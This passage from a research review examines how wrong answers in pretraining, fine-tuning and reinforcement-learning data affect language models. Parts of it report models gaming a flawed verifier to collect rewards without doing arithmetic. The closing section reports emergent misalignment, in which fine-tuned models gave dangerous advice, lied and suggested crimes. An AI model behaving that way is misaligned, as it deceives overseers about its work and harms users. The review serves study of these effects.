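| By one false rule | 49.3–50.7% |

The right answer lost its advantage when the model could learn which wrong answer to expect, and this held up to the largest model size. In the 474-million-parameter models, the right answer was still well ahead, with about 43% of the probability, while the wrong answer chosen by the rule had about 24% and the other possible wrong answers shared the remaining third. The scores of 43–45% therefore don't show that the models came to favour the predictable falsehood. The models may have been less sure of the arithmetic itself, but Krestnikov kept only ratios of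 probabilities, which cannot separate the two explanations.

One consistent false rule did lose share to the right answer. It added the same amount to the first multiplication in each problem and left the rest of the working correct. The right answer's share was 62.6% at 3.5 million parameters and 55.6% at 86 million. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this exception, so it remains unclear what a false rule needs, besides consistency, to keep its share.

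### What Krestnikov withdrew

The first version of the study claimed that models reject a false system more strongly the more complicated it is, because two experiments had seemed to show this. In one, each problem's error in the corpus came from a set of false rules, and going from one rule to two raised the right answer's win rate from 47% to 79%. But the right answer's share of the probability barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The win rate rose because the models split the remaining probability between two wrong answers.

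The other experiment used a single false rule that required the model to store between one and 64 numbers. When Krestnikov counted only the wrong answer in the corpus, the right answer's share in models with 86 million parameters rose from 55.6% to 71.8% as the rule required more numbers. When Krestnikov counted all the possible wrong answers, the share fell slightly, from 55.6% to 51.3%. Again, the models were unsure which wrong answer would appear, and the usual comparison mistook that uncertainty for a preference for the truth.

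Krestnikov also withdrew two other claims. The first was that models favour simple false rules over the truth, but this apparent preference was an effect of answer length. The second was that the advantage over scattered errors appears at every model size. Compression may still explain the remaining results, but neither experiment measured it.

The surviving results have limits too. The models with over a billion parameters were trained on less than half of their data, and even these are far smaller than commercial models. A 413-million-parameter model with the older GPT-2 design scored only 51.2% against random errors, so the advantage may depend partly on the architecture. All the clean measurements of this advantage come from maths.

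Even if we accept the gain of five to nine points as reported, it is modest compared with the effect of splitting the wrong votes. When the 86-million-parameter models wrote their own solutions, always choosing the most probable next character, those trained with random errors solved 52.8% of problems and those trained with a consistent rule solved 35.5%. Splitting could account for much of that 17.3-point gap.

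### How much frequency decides

In the experiments described so far, right and wrong answers were equally common. When one was more common and the errors followed a consistent rule, models usually favored the more common answer. When 60% of solutions followed the false rule, Krestnikov's smallest models gave the false solution a higher probability than the correct one in 72% of cases. When 80% did, the figure was 90%. The usual comparison is fair here because the rule produces only one wrong answer for each problem.

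Random errors were less damaging even when they outnumbered correct solutions. With four random errors for every correct solution, the correct answer made up 20% of the data, but the 86-million-parameter models assigned it 36% of the probability, or 31% among answers of equal length. So its advantage did not shrink as errors became more common.

Other work suggests that the strength of the frequency effect varies between models. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes an experiment that trained three models further from the same checkpoints (saved copies) and changed only how often each of two rival answers appeared with certain keywords. More exposure raised an answer's probability relative to its rival's in all nine runs, but the effect was about ten times as strong in Ministral as in Llama.

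Simple counts also miss much of what a model learns from its corpus. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, picked facts that the open model OLMo 2 had just learned, such as the capital of France. They returned to an earlier checkpoint, replaced the documents that mentioned both halves of a fact ("France" and "Paris") and trained the model again on the edited data. Accuracy on those facts fell, but it stayed 31–67 percentage points above the score for always guessing the most common answer. The model stopped learning the facts only when the researchers replaced every document that mentioned either half. Some of the remaining knowledge may come from documents earlier in training or from chains of related facts. Similarly, in *LMEnt* (2025), a set of models and data for tracing facts through pretraining, the largest model forgot some facts that had appeared over a thousand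 times in its training data and learned others that had appeared ten times or fewer.

### Style and source

When two claims are equally common, the way documents present them can determine which one a model favors. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) wrote contradictory biographies of 1,000 fictional people, giving each person one set of facts in one style and a different set in another. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on equal numbers of biographies in each style. Each fact had only one competing version, so the result could not be due to errors being split among several alternatives.

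| Styles compared | How often the first style's version was more probable |
| --- | --- |
| Newspaper or novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report or novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper or social media | 60.7% |
| Correct or poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper or scientific report | 50.3% |

The newspaper version still had the advantage when the test sentences were in the style of a novel, so the model was not just matching their style. In a separate series of models, the advantage of newspapers over social media grew with model size.

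Li, Cao and colleagues suspected that models favour formal text because its claims usually agree with the rest of the corpus. To test this, they invented two groups of newspapers that gave contradictory biographies of the same people. For some people, most of the other biographies in the training data supported group A. The model also gave group A's version a higher probability for people who had no other biographies in the data. It did so even when the groups differed only in whether their issue numbers were above or below 1,000. In a test with real styles, the model stopped favouring newspapers over novels when both had equal support, and it favoured novels when they had nine times as much support.

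Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, had already found that such a cue can change how much a model learns from later documents. They gave famous people meaningless aliases and wrote definitions such as "xyz is Cleopatra", each marked with one of two random strings. The first stage of fine-tuning also included questions about the aliases. The answers always agreed with definitions marked with one string and contradicted those marked with the other.

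The second stage contained only new definitions, with no questions to show which were right. The model still answered later questions more accurately when the new definition carried the reliable string. The difference was small but significant, and it grew with model size and with the string's reliability in the first stage. When the researchers asked directly who an alias stood for, the model did even better on definitions marked with a string it had never seen before, a result that remains unexplained.

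Both experiments used artificial data and fine-tuning, so they are weak evidence about how much these cues matter in pretraining. They do suggest that consistent errors pose a further danger. A model can judge a source's reliability only by how well that source predicts other text. If many sites repeat the same false claims, each site makes the others look reliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories could gain credibility in this way.

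A cue can mislead a model even if every training answer is correct. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on multiple-choice questions with a note that pointed to one of the options. The more often the note was right during training, the more often the models followed it later when it was wrong.

A model that favours reliable-looking text in training won't necessarily do so when it reads a document in a prompt. Augenstein (2025), reviewing her group's research in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that models make more use of text from fact-checking sites, probably because it is direct and assertive, and that references to external sources make little difference.

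### The company a claim keeps

A model can also use the other claims in a document as a cue. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to say that the Earth is flat, so a model that can classify the first claim as false can better predict the second. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues propose this as one reason models develop an internal signal separating true statements from false ones (*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, 2025).

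They tested the idea with a very small network and sequences of two facts, which were either both right or both replaced by random answers. The network first memorised the facts. Later it learned to tell from the first fact whether the sequence was reliable. If the first fact was wrong, the network became less confident about the second.

Their evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. In a collection of news articles, annotators had labelled about 2% of events as certainly false, and two events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as expected by chance. But such labels usually show whether an event took place according to the article. An article that correctly reports a cancelled meeting would count as containing a false event, so the clustering is little evidence about misinformation.

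The internal signal has the same weakness as the source cues. In this experiment, "true" means the most frequent answer in the training data. Random errors stand out because they differ from that answer, but a popular misconception would be the most frequent answer, so the network would treat documents that contradict it as unreliable.

### Both answers can stay in the model

A model trained on two contradictory answers may give one and still retain the other. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained four models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on biographies of fictional people, including two contradictory biographies for half of the people. For comparison, they trained copies of the models without the contradictions. They then estimated what each model would predict if it stopped at each layer, or successive stage, of its calculation.

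In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, both copies became steadily more certain up to about layer 40. After that, the copy without contradictions kept growing more certain, while the other became less certain as the rival answer gained probability. The other three models showed the same pattern, with the conflict appearing in their final layers.

Pham and colleagues could often switch a model from one answer to the other by strengthening the attention heads that supported the alternative. This worked in 84–99% of cases with the fictional biographies, but in only 48–78% when the contradictions concerned real subjects that had already appeared in the pretraining data. With the real subjects, fewer heads supported just one of the two answers. The researchers also looked for a common set of heads that resolves all such conflicts and did not find one, though their search was fairly coarse. They suggest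 that a model stores the conflicting facts separately, and that the prompt determines which one has the stronger signal.

That would fit the earlier hockey example, in which the model's answer depended on the wording of the prompt.

### What is true and what sounds true

Popular misconceptions are consistent errors that also sound plausible. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models distinguish truth from plausibility, using many pretraining checkpoints of two open model families, OLMo 3 and Apertus. Each prompt gave correctly labeled examples of obviously true or false claims, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The model then had to judge a claim whose plausibility is misleading, such as the true claim that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there.

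On such claims, the models switched back and forth between judging by truth and judging by plausibility as training went on, rather than improving steadily. They behaved similarly in other tests where an easy pattern suggested the wrong answer. In one, the answers to the sample sums were 1, 2 and 3, but the answer to the next sum was not 4. OLMo 3 with 32 billion parameters scored 81% on this test after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable throughout, so a developer who watched only those would not have noticed the swings.

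Larger models generally relied less on the easy patterns, but they still switched when tasks were harder. Averaging five checkpoints reduced the problem without removing it. A single training step had almost no effect on the results, which makes ordinary jitter in training a less likely explanation. Wen and colleagues think that general and shallow ways of answering compete for space in the model, and that the text in each stretch of training may determine which one wins. They did not trace any switch to particular false documents, but their results mean that testing one checkpoint can give a misleading picture of how a model handles misconceptions.

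### An experiment on natural text

None of these studies shows whether agreement between errors matters as much in a real corpus as in Krestnikov's maths problems. Researchers could test this with the method of Nadkarni and colleagues. They would choose facts that an open model has not yet learned, edit half of the documents that state each fact, leaving the right answer in the other half, and repeat that stretch of pretraining. The edits could come in four versions.

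| Wrong answers in the edited half | What the version would test |
| --- | --- |
| Different in each document | Whether the truth gains on scattered errors outside maths |
| The same in every document | Whether a repeated falsehood keeps its share |
| The same in every document, with related pages changed to fit | Whether other facts in the corpus support the truth |
| Determined by the type of website | Whether a learnable pattern of errors does extra harm |

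Changing the related pages matters because a falsehood in natural text is usually connected to other facts. A false capital conflicts with pages about the country's parliament and embassies, whereas a false rule in the maths corpus mostly conflicts with correct solutions to the same problems. Krestnikov has one result suggesting that such connections help. With extra steps that checked answers against another kind of task, the right answer beat a consistent false rule in 60–71% of comparisons, up from about half. But this result comes from the usual comparison, and there is no figure for the share of probability to confirm it.

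Each fact would also need a short list of possible answers. When Krestnikov tried to measure the share on Wikipedia names, each question had about 2,760 possible wrong answers, and even a model trained on unaltered text assigned only 5.6% of the total probability to the right one. The month of an event would work better, since it has only 11 wrong answers, all about equally long. Another copy of the model, trained on the unedited documents, would show how much probability goes to wrong months even without the edits.

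Each version would need several runs, because Nadkarni and colleagues got different results even when they repeated training on identical data. The researchers would also have to test several later checkpoints, because Wen and colleagues found sudden switches.

If the right month got more than half of the probability against scattered errors but only half against a repeated one, the maths result would carry over to natural text. Filters should then concentrate on claims that many documents repeat. If the right month also beat the repeated error, but lost that advantage once the related pages agreed with the falsehood, the main danger would be limited to sets of false claims that support one another, since the rest of the corpus would contradict an isolated misconception.

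## Does the stage of training at which errors enter matter?

Arguments for leaving errors in a corpus, including the one Mohri and colleagues make, are based on pretraining, where correct sentences far outnumber wrong ones. Later stages use much smaller datasets, sometimes only a few hundred examples, so each wrong answer has more influence. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the recorded answers, including every mistake, but reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards pushes a model towards a wrong answer only if the model already gives that answer some of the time.

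### Wrong answers and misspelled questions

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares wrong labels, typing errors and grammatical errors. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2 (0.5 billion) and Llama-2 (7 billion) on three tasks: judging whether a review is positive or negative, answering questions about a passage, and translating English into French. They corrupted 20%, 30% or 40% of the examples. To make wrong labels, they flipped the sentiment or swapped in an answer or translation from elsewhere in the dataset. The typing errors and grammatical errors (such as "a apple") affected only the input.

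All scores in the table are out of 100. The question-answering and translation scores measure overlap with the correct text.

| Task and model | Clean data | 20% wrong labels | 30% wrong labels | 40% wrong labels | 40% typing errors | 40% grammatical errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment, GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| Sentiment, Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
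| Sentiment, Llama-2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 |
| Questions, GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 | 44.0 | 35.7 |
| Questions, Qwen2 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
| Questions, Llama-2 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 | 83.7 | 86.5 |
| Translation, GPT-2 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Translation, Qwen2 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 | 44.5 | 44.2 |
| Translation, Llama-2 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 | 52.0 | 52.7 |

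Wrong labels did by far the most damage, while typing and grammatical errors made little difference and sometimes seemed to help. One reason is that these models learned to predict only the answer, which was still correct when the question was misspelled. In pretraining, a model would learn to predict the misspelling too.

The sentiment and translation results fit the idea that errors do less harm when they are scattered across many wrong answers. A sentiment label has only one possible wrong value, so flipping 40% of the labels leaves the right answer ahead by only 60 to 40. The wrong translations came from all over the dataset, so no single one was common, and the two larger models lost less than 2.5 points. The question-answering results don't fit, because the wrong answers were just as scattered but hurt the same two models badly.

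Some of the numbers are erratic. Llama-2 did much better on questions with 40% wrong answers than with 30%, and its sentiment score was higher with 30% wrong labels than with none. The researchers repeated only one accuracy test with new random seeds, the one for Llama-2's sentiment score with 40% wrong labels, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single figure.

They also compared the internal activity of models trained on clean and corrupted data. Activity in the early layers stayed nearly the same. The later layers, which hold most of the information about the task, generally changed more, and wrong labels changed them the most. The models' attention patterns (which words the models draw on) barely changed. Internal activity also changed on test examples where the model's prediction stayed the same, so accuracy alone understates how much the errors changed a model.

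### Learning from a weaker model

Fine-tuning labels often come from another model, whose mistakes are not random. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. They measured how much of the gap between the two models GPT-4 recovered:

$$\frac{\text{strong model trained on weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model trained on true labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

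If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong one scores 90% when trained on true labels and 75% when trained on weak ones, the strong model has recovered half the gap. Burns and colleagues found roughly this recovery on language tasks. The strong model had already learned a lot about these tasks in pretraining, so it could learn from the labels which task to do without copying every mistake. When they changed the training to let GPT-4 keep confident answers that contradicted the labels, it recovered nearly 80% of the gap. The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

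A strong model can still learn the weak model's mistakes if they follow a pattern. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) proves, for a class of regression problems, that the strong model improves on the weak one by at least as much as it fails to fit the weak model's labels. The result therefore guarantees no gain for a strong model that reproduces those labels perfectly. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) reports that the gains depend on the two models having learned different things, and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models get more capable. This is a problem for training on a weak model's labels because a strong model is unlikely to reject a mistake that it would have made itself.

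### How a wrong answer key becomes a wrong reward

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model never sees the stored answer. It samples a group of solutions to each problem, and a program called a verifier gives each solution a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the stored one and 0 if it doesn't. A common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), then compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

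$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

The result is called the *advantage*. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the right answer to a problem is 12, and the model samples eight solutions. Four of them end in 12, two in 15, one in 10 and one in 9.

| Stored answer | Advantage of each "12" | Advantage of each "15" | Advantage of "10" and "9" |
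| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 (right) | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 15 (wrong) | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 37 (wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the stored answer is 15, training reinforces a mistake and discourages all four correct solutions. If it is 37, no solution earns a reward, so the model learns nothing from the problem. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a wrong stored answer *active* if the model sometimes produces it and *inactive* if it never does.

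Supervised fine-tuning works almost the other way round. If the model gives the recorded answer a probability $p$, the cross-entropy loss pushes that answer up in proportion to $1-p$. The push is strongest for answers to which the model gives the lowest probability, so a recorded answer of 37 would have more effect than one of 15.

Yang and colleagues tested both kinds of wrong answer by training a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on 800 maths problems. The inactive errors were strings the model was unlikely to write, and the active errors were wrong answers it had just produced. The model's average score on six maths tests was 24.8 before this training.

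| Share of stored answers that are wrong | Score with inactive errors | Score with active errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

Inactive errors acted much like missing data. When 90% of the problems had inactive errors, the model had only 80 usable problems but still improved by more than 11 points, whereas with 90% active errors it ended up worse than it started. At intermediate shares, the two kinds did similar damage in maths, but on three tests of other subjects, active errors lowered scores by 8 points more than inactive ones at a share of 50%.

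### Gains from random rewards

In a well-known experiment, *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in maths, with several kinds of reward. The results seemed to show that the accuracy of the answer key hardly matters. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a test of 500 problems.

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
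| --- | --- |
| Matching the right answer | 29.1 |
| Matching the model's own most common answer, right or wrong | 27.1 |
| Matching a wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Winning a coin flip | 21.4 |
| Putting an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The researchers suggest that training brought out skills the model already had. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it couldn't run the code. Of those solutions, 60.9% were correct, compared with 28% of the others. Every kind of reward raised the share of solutions with code to around 90% or higher. Without any rewards, the model's score rose to 64.4% when the researchers made it begin each solution with a sentence about using Python.

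Rewards assigned by coin flip can push a model in a consistent direction, even though they have nothing to do with its answers. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how far training can move a token's probability in one update. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 2% can rise only to 2.4%, whereas a token at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching the limit. Clipping therefore holds back rare tokens more than common ones, so random rewards end up strengthening the model's existing tendencies. Without clipping, performance in their runs rose or fell by chance.

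These gains don't carry over well to other models or to newer tests. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little from coin-flip rewards or rewards for wrong answers, and some got worse. On problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held after the Qwen model's training data ended, rewarding right answers had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

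Qwen had probably seen many of the MATH-500 problems before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested this by giving models the first 60% of each problem. Qwen could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems from these openings and a Llama model only 3.8%, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies. On a test without problems Qwen had already seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* also argues that Qwen's starting score was too low because the prompt format didn't suit it, which would make any later gain look bigger. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found small gains on LiveMathBench, a newer test, but the gains came on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random.

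Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. Gupta and Joshi cite work arguing that clipping has too small an effect to explain the gains. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues warn that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models may not reflect real improvements in ability.

### Wrong answers that were right

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked a random sample of 20 answers that Shao and colleagues had used as wrong answers, and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the dataset stored only one. In other cases, the checking program had failed to match two formats of the same answer.

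They then used GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer to each problem, and used a program and a second model to compare the valid answers with the supposedly wrong ones. After two rounds of refinement, they checked a sample of 100 judgements by the second model and found no mistakes. The procedure removed 16.4% of the data, leaving a dataset of 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

After training on these wrong answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct ones, and 10 and 8.5 points lower on the AIME and AMC competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The average loss rose from 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were.

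The correct answers in the old dataset probably explain only part of the disagreement. Training on wrong answers instead of right ones lowered MATH-500 scores by 5 points in Shao and colleagues' experiment and by 9 in Zhu and Kang's. If the loss is proportional to the share of wrong answers, making 16.4% of the answers correct would recover only about 1.5 of those 4 extra points. The surprising result also partly remained, since the model trained only on wrong answers still did better than the untrained model on its first attempt at a problem. When each model had several attempts, the trained model did worse, by up to 6.1 points.

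The source of the wrong answers helps to explain this. Shao and colleagues had the model solve each problem 64 times, took its most common answer and kept the problems where that answer was wrong. Each stored answer was therefore a mistake the model already made often, and the model received more than twice as much reward when trained on these answers as when trained on correct ones. Zhu and Kang describe this as a loop in which the model becomes more confident in its old mistakes and explores fewer alternatives.

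Random answers did even more damage. When Zhu and Kang replaced each stored answer with a random whole number from 1 to 1,000, the model ended up 6.7 to 27.8 points below its score before training. This is compatible with the gains from coin flips, because a coin flip gives every solution the same chance of a reward, while a random answer key rewards the same wrong number every time the problem comes up. Matches are rare, but if one solution in a group of 16 matches, it gets a large advantage of 3.87, and the other 15 get −0.26 each. This may be how the decline begins, though the experiment didn't isolate the cause.

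### Human errors in database queries

Zhu and Kang also studied human mistakes, in BIRD, a dataset of English questions that are each paired with a database query meant to find the answer. They took 600 training examples at random, and one researcher proposed corrections while another checked them. They corrected 372 of the examples, or 62%.

They then trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters on either the original or the corrected examples. A model earned a reward when its query returned the same result as the stored query. The models trained on the original examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower on a separate test set, whose errors other researchers had corrected.

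So even very large models did not overcome these errors. But 600 examples is a small dataset, and the experiment can't show whether 60,000 equally flawed examples would have closed the gap. They might have if the annotators' mistakes were random.

### When errors only slow learning

Other researchers have worked out how many wrong rewards a model can tolerate. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe a verifier by two error rates, the share of wrong answers that it accepts and the share of right answers that it rejects. They combine the two into one number:

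$$J = 1 - \text{share of wrong answers accepted} - \text{share of right answers rejected}$$

If a verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, $J$ is 0.7. This is the difference between a right answer's chance of a reward (80%) and a wrong answer's (10%). If $p$ is the model's probability of giving a wrong answer, their model of GRPO predicts that it changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -c\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

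where $c$ is a positive constant and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Wrong answers die out if $J$ is positive and take over if it is negative. If $J$ is zero, the model drifts without learning. As long as $J$ is positive, the theory predicts that errors slow learning without changing where it ends. When both error rates are the same, $J$ equals the factor $1-2\eta$ from Angluin and Laird's analysis of random label noise.

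Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python programs and flipped some of its rewards at random. Accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted. But real training runs are limited in length, so a model that learns slowly may not finish learning before training stops. With clean rewards, the model reached 20.8% accuracy. With $J$ at 0.3, according to Gupta and Joshi, it reached 16.0% if most of the errors were correct programs marked wrong and 14.6% if most were wrong programs marked correct.

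Other experiments with random flips found similar tolerance, within limits. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that the best score stayed within 2 points of the clean run when rewards were flipped for up to 15% of whole groups. Flipping rewards for 10% of individual solutions did more harm, lowering scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a Qwen model scored 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with flipped rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. A Llama model collapsed at 30%, where the theory predicts only slower learning. In the survey, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used Qwen, so the more optimistic results may depend on that model family.

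### Why a wrong answer key is different

The theory assumes that the chance of a wrong reward depends only on whether the solution is right. A wrong answer key breaks this assumption, because it rejects every right solution to its problem and accepts every solution with one particular mistake. The share of right answers rejected is then 100%, so for that problem

$$J = -\,\text{share of wrong answers accepted}$$

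This is zero if the model never gives the stored answer and negative if it sometimes does. Yang and colleagues make the same distinction between inactive and active errors.

An average over the dataset hides this. Suppose half of the keys are right, and each of the others accepts 30% of the model's wrong solutions. Training then pushes the model towards a mistake on half of the problems, but the average $J$ is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-0.3) = 0.35$, which suggests that learning will be slower but successful.

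Flipping the rewards for a whole question also makes $J$ negative on that question, yet the Qwen model performed well despite this. A flip spreads the reward across every wrong answer, whereas a wrong key rewards only one. This may be the same difference between scattered and consistent errors that Krestnikov found in pretraining, though these experiments also differed in their models and algorithms.

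Gupta and Joshi attribute the disagreement to the type of error tested. The studies that concluded an imperfect verifier is good enough mostly tested random flips, while Zhu and Kang tested wrong answers that matched the model's own mistakes.

A verifier's mistakes can also form a pattern across problems. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), researchers trained models on arithmetic with a verifier that wrongly accepted any solution containing the word "python". Accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the verifier worked properly, because the model earned rewards without doing the sums. It didn't exploit a similar flaw that earned the reward only half the time.

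Flaws in real verifiers are not always easy to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined coding problems whose tests accept some wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi report that these tests raised the model's training reward by 8.37 points but changed its accuracy on new problems by only 0.2, and that the number of wrongly accepted programs did not grow during training.

### Correcting the rewards

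If a developer knows a verifier's error rates, a simple formula can cancel them out on average. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, replace each reward $r$ with

$$\frac{r - \text{share of wrong answers accepted}}{J}$$

For the verifier that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, a reward of 1 becomes 1.29 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.14. A right answer then receives $0.8 \times 1.29 - 0.2 \times 0.14 = 1$ on average, and a wrong one receives $0.1 \times 1.29 - 0.9 \times 0.14 = 0$, which are the correct rewards. When $J$ is close to zero, the corrected rewards become very large and training becomes unstable. Cai and colleagues therefore offer a second version that needs only the share of right answers the verifier rejects. They estimate this share during training by having a small language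 model recheck a sample of the rejected answers.

This second version suits verifiers that reject correct answers because of their format, which is a common fault. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. The correction raised the average score from 20.4 to 31.2 with artificial errors of this kind, and by 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers.

The correction did not help with wrong answer keys. Zhu and Kang tested it on data in which half the stored answers were wrong, and even gave it the true error rate. They also tried four other algorithms that might have made training more stable. All five did worse than ordinary GRPO trained on clean data, by 3.1 to 7.3 points, and none was consistently much better than GRPO trained on the same flawed data. The correction did not consistently improve results on the database queries either.

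Yang and colleagues try to correct wrong stored answers during training. After a few passes over the data, their method replaces a stored answer with the model's own most common answer if that answer has stayed the same over time and makes up a growing share of the samples. When half of the stored answers were wrong, the method raised the average maths score from 35.5 to 41.9 for active errors and from 36.1 to 44.9 for inactive ones. More than 90% of the answers it selected were correct.

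The method relies on the model learning from problems whose stored answers are correct and applying what it learns to problems whose stored answers are wrong. In their proof, Yang and colleagues assume that the model starts out more likely to give the right answer than the stored wrong one. Zhu and Kang's dataset contains only problems where the model started out more likely to give the stored wrong answer, so at first the method would leave each wrong answer unchanged. The only remedy in Gupta and Joshi's survey that worked on those errors was to recheck the stored answers.

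## Do wrong answers change conduct beyond their subject?

Wrong answers about one subject can change how a model behaves on others, though most of the experiments so far measured their effect on accuracy in the same subject. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. The model then gave dangerous medical advice, lied and praised Nazis in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that about 20% of the model's answers to a set of test questions were misaligned, and 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

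Insecure code can hurt whoever runs it, so this experiment leaves open whether answers that are merely incorrect have the same effect.

### Training on wrong advice

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested wrong answers in eight fields: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, maths and science. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each field and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The obviously wrong answers were often cartoonish, such as advice never to see a doctor. The subtly wrong ones had more technical detail and were harder to spot.

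The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set and tested it with 44 prompts on other subjects. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, at similar rates, and none of the correct sets did. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones. Scoring may explain part of that gap, because models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd or satirical replies, which Wang and colleagues counted as incoherent rather than misaligned. They also found broad misalignment when they used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for inaccurate answers.

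But wrong advice about health or cars can still be harmful. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, used safer material: school maths problems, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. They had a model write wrong answers and make them worse in three rounds of rewriting, then sorted the results into five levels of wrongness. For a problem whose answer is 108, a mildly wrong solution has a small error in the last multiplication and gives 110, while one at the top level contains several misread numbers and gives 240. One trivia answer at the top level is that the Eiffel Tower is floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

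In a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters fine-tuned on the maths answers, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% with the mildest errors to over 60% with the worst. The other three subjects showed the same trend, and the models lost little general ability. The OpenAI study's finding that subtle errors do slightly more damage than obvious ones seems to conflict with this, but the two studies probably used "subtle" for different things. The mildest maths errors were slips that a careful person might make, whereas the subtle errors in the OpenAI study were confident bad advice.

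### What kind of speaker gives such answers

The leading explanation is that the model learns to imitate a kind of speaker. Pretraining text is by and about many sorts of people, including liars, bullies and people who give terrible advice as a joke. To predict this text, a model has to represent how these characters talk. Fine-tuning on bad advice then favors any change that makes bad advice more probable. An easy way to make it more probable is to strengthen an existing character who would give it, which also strengthens the character's other habits.

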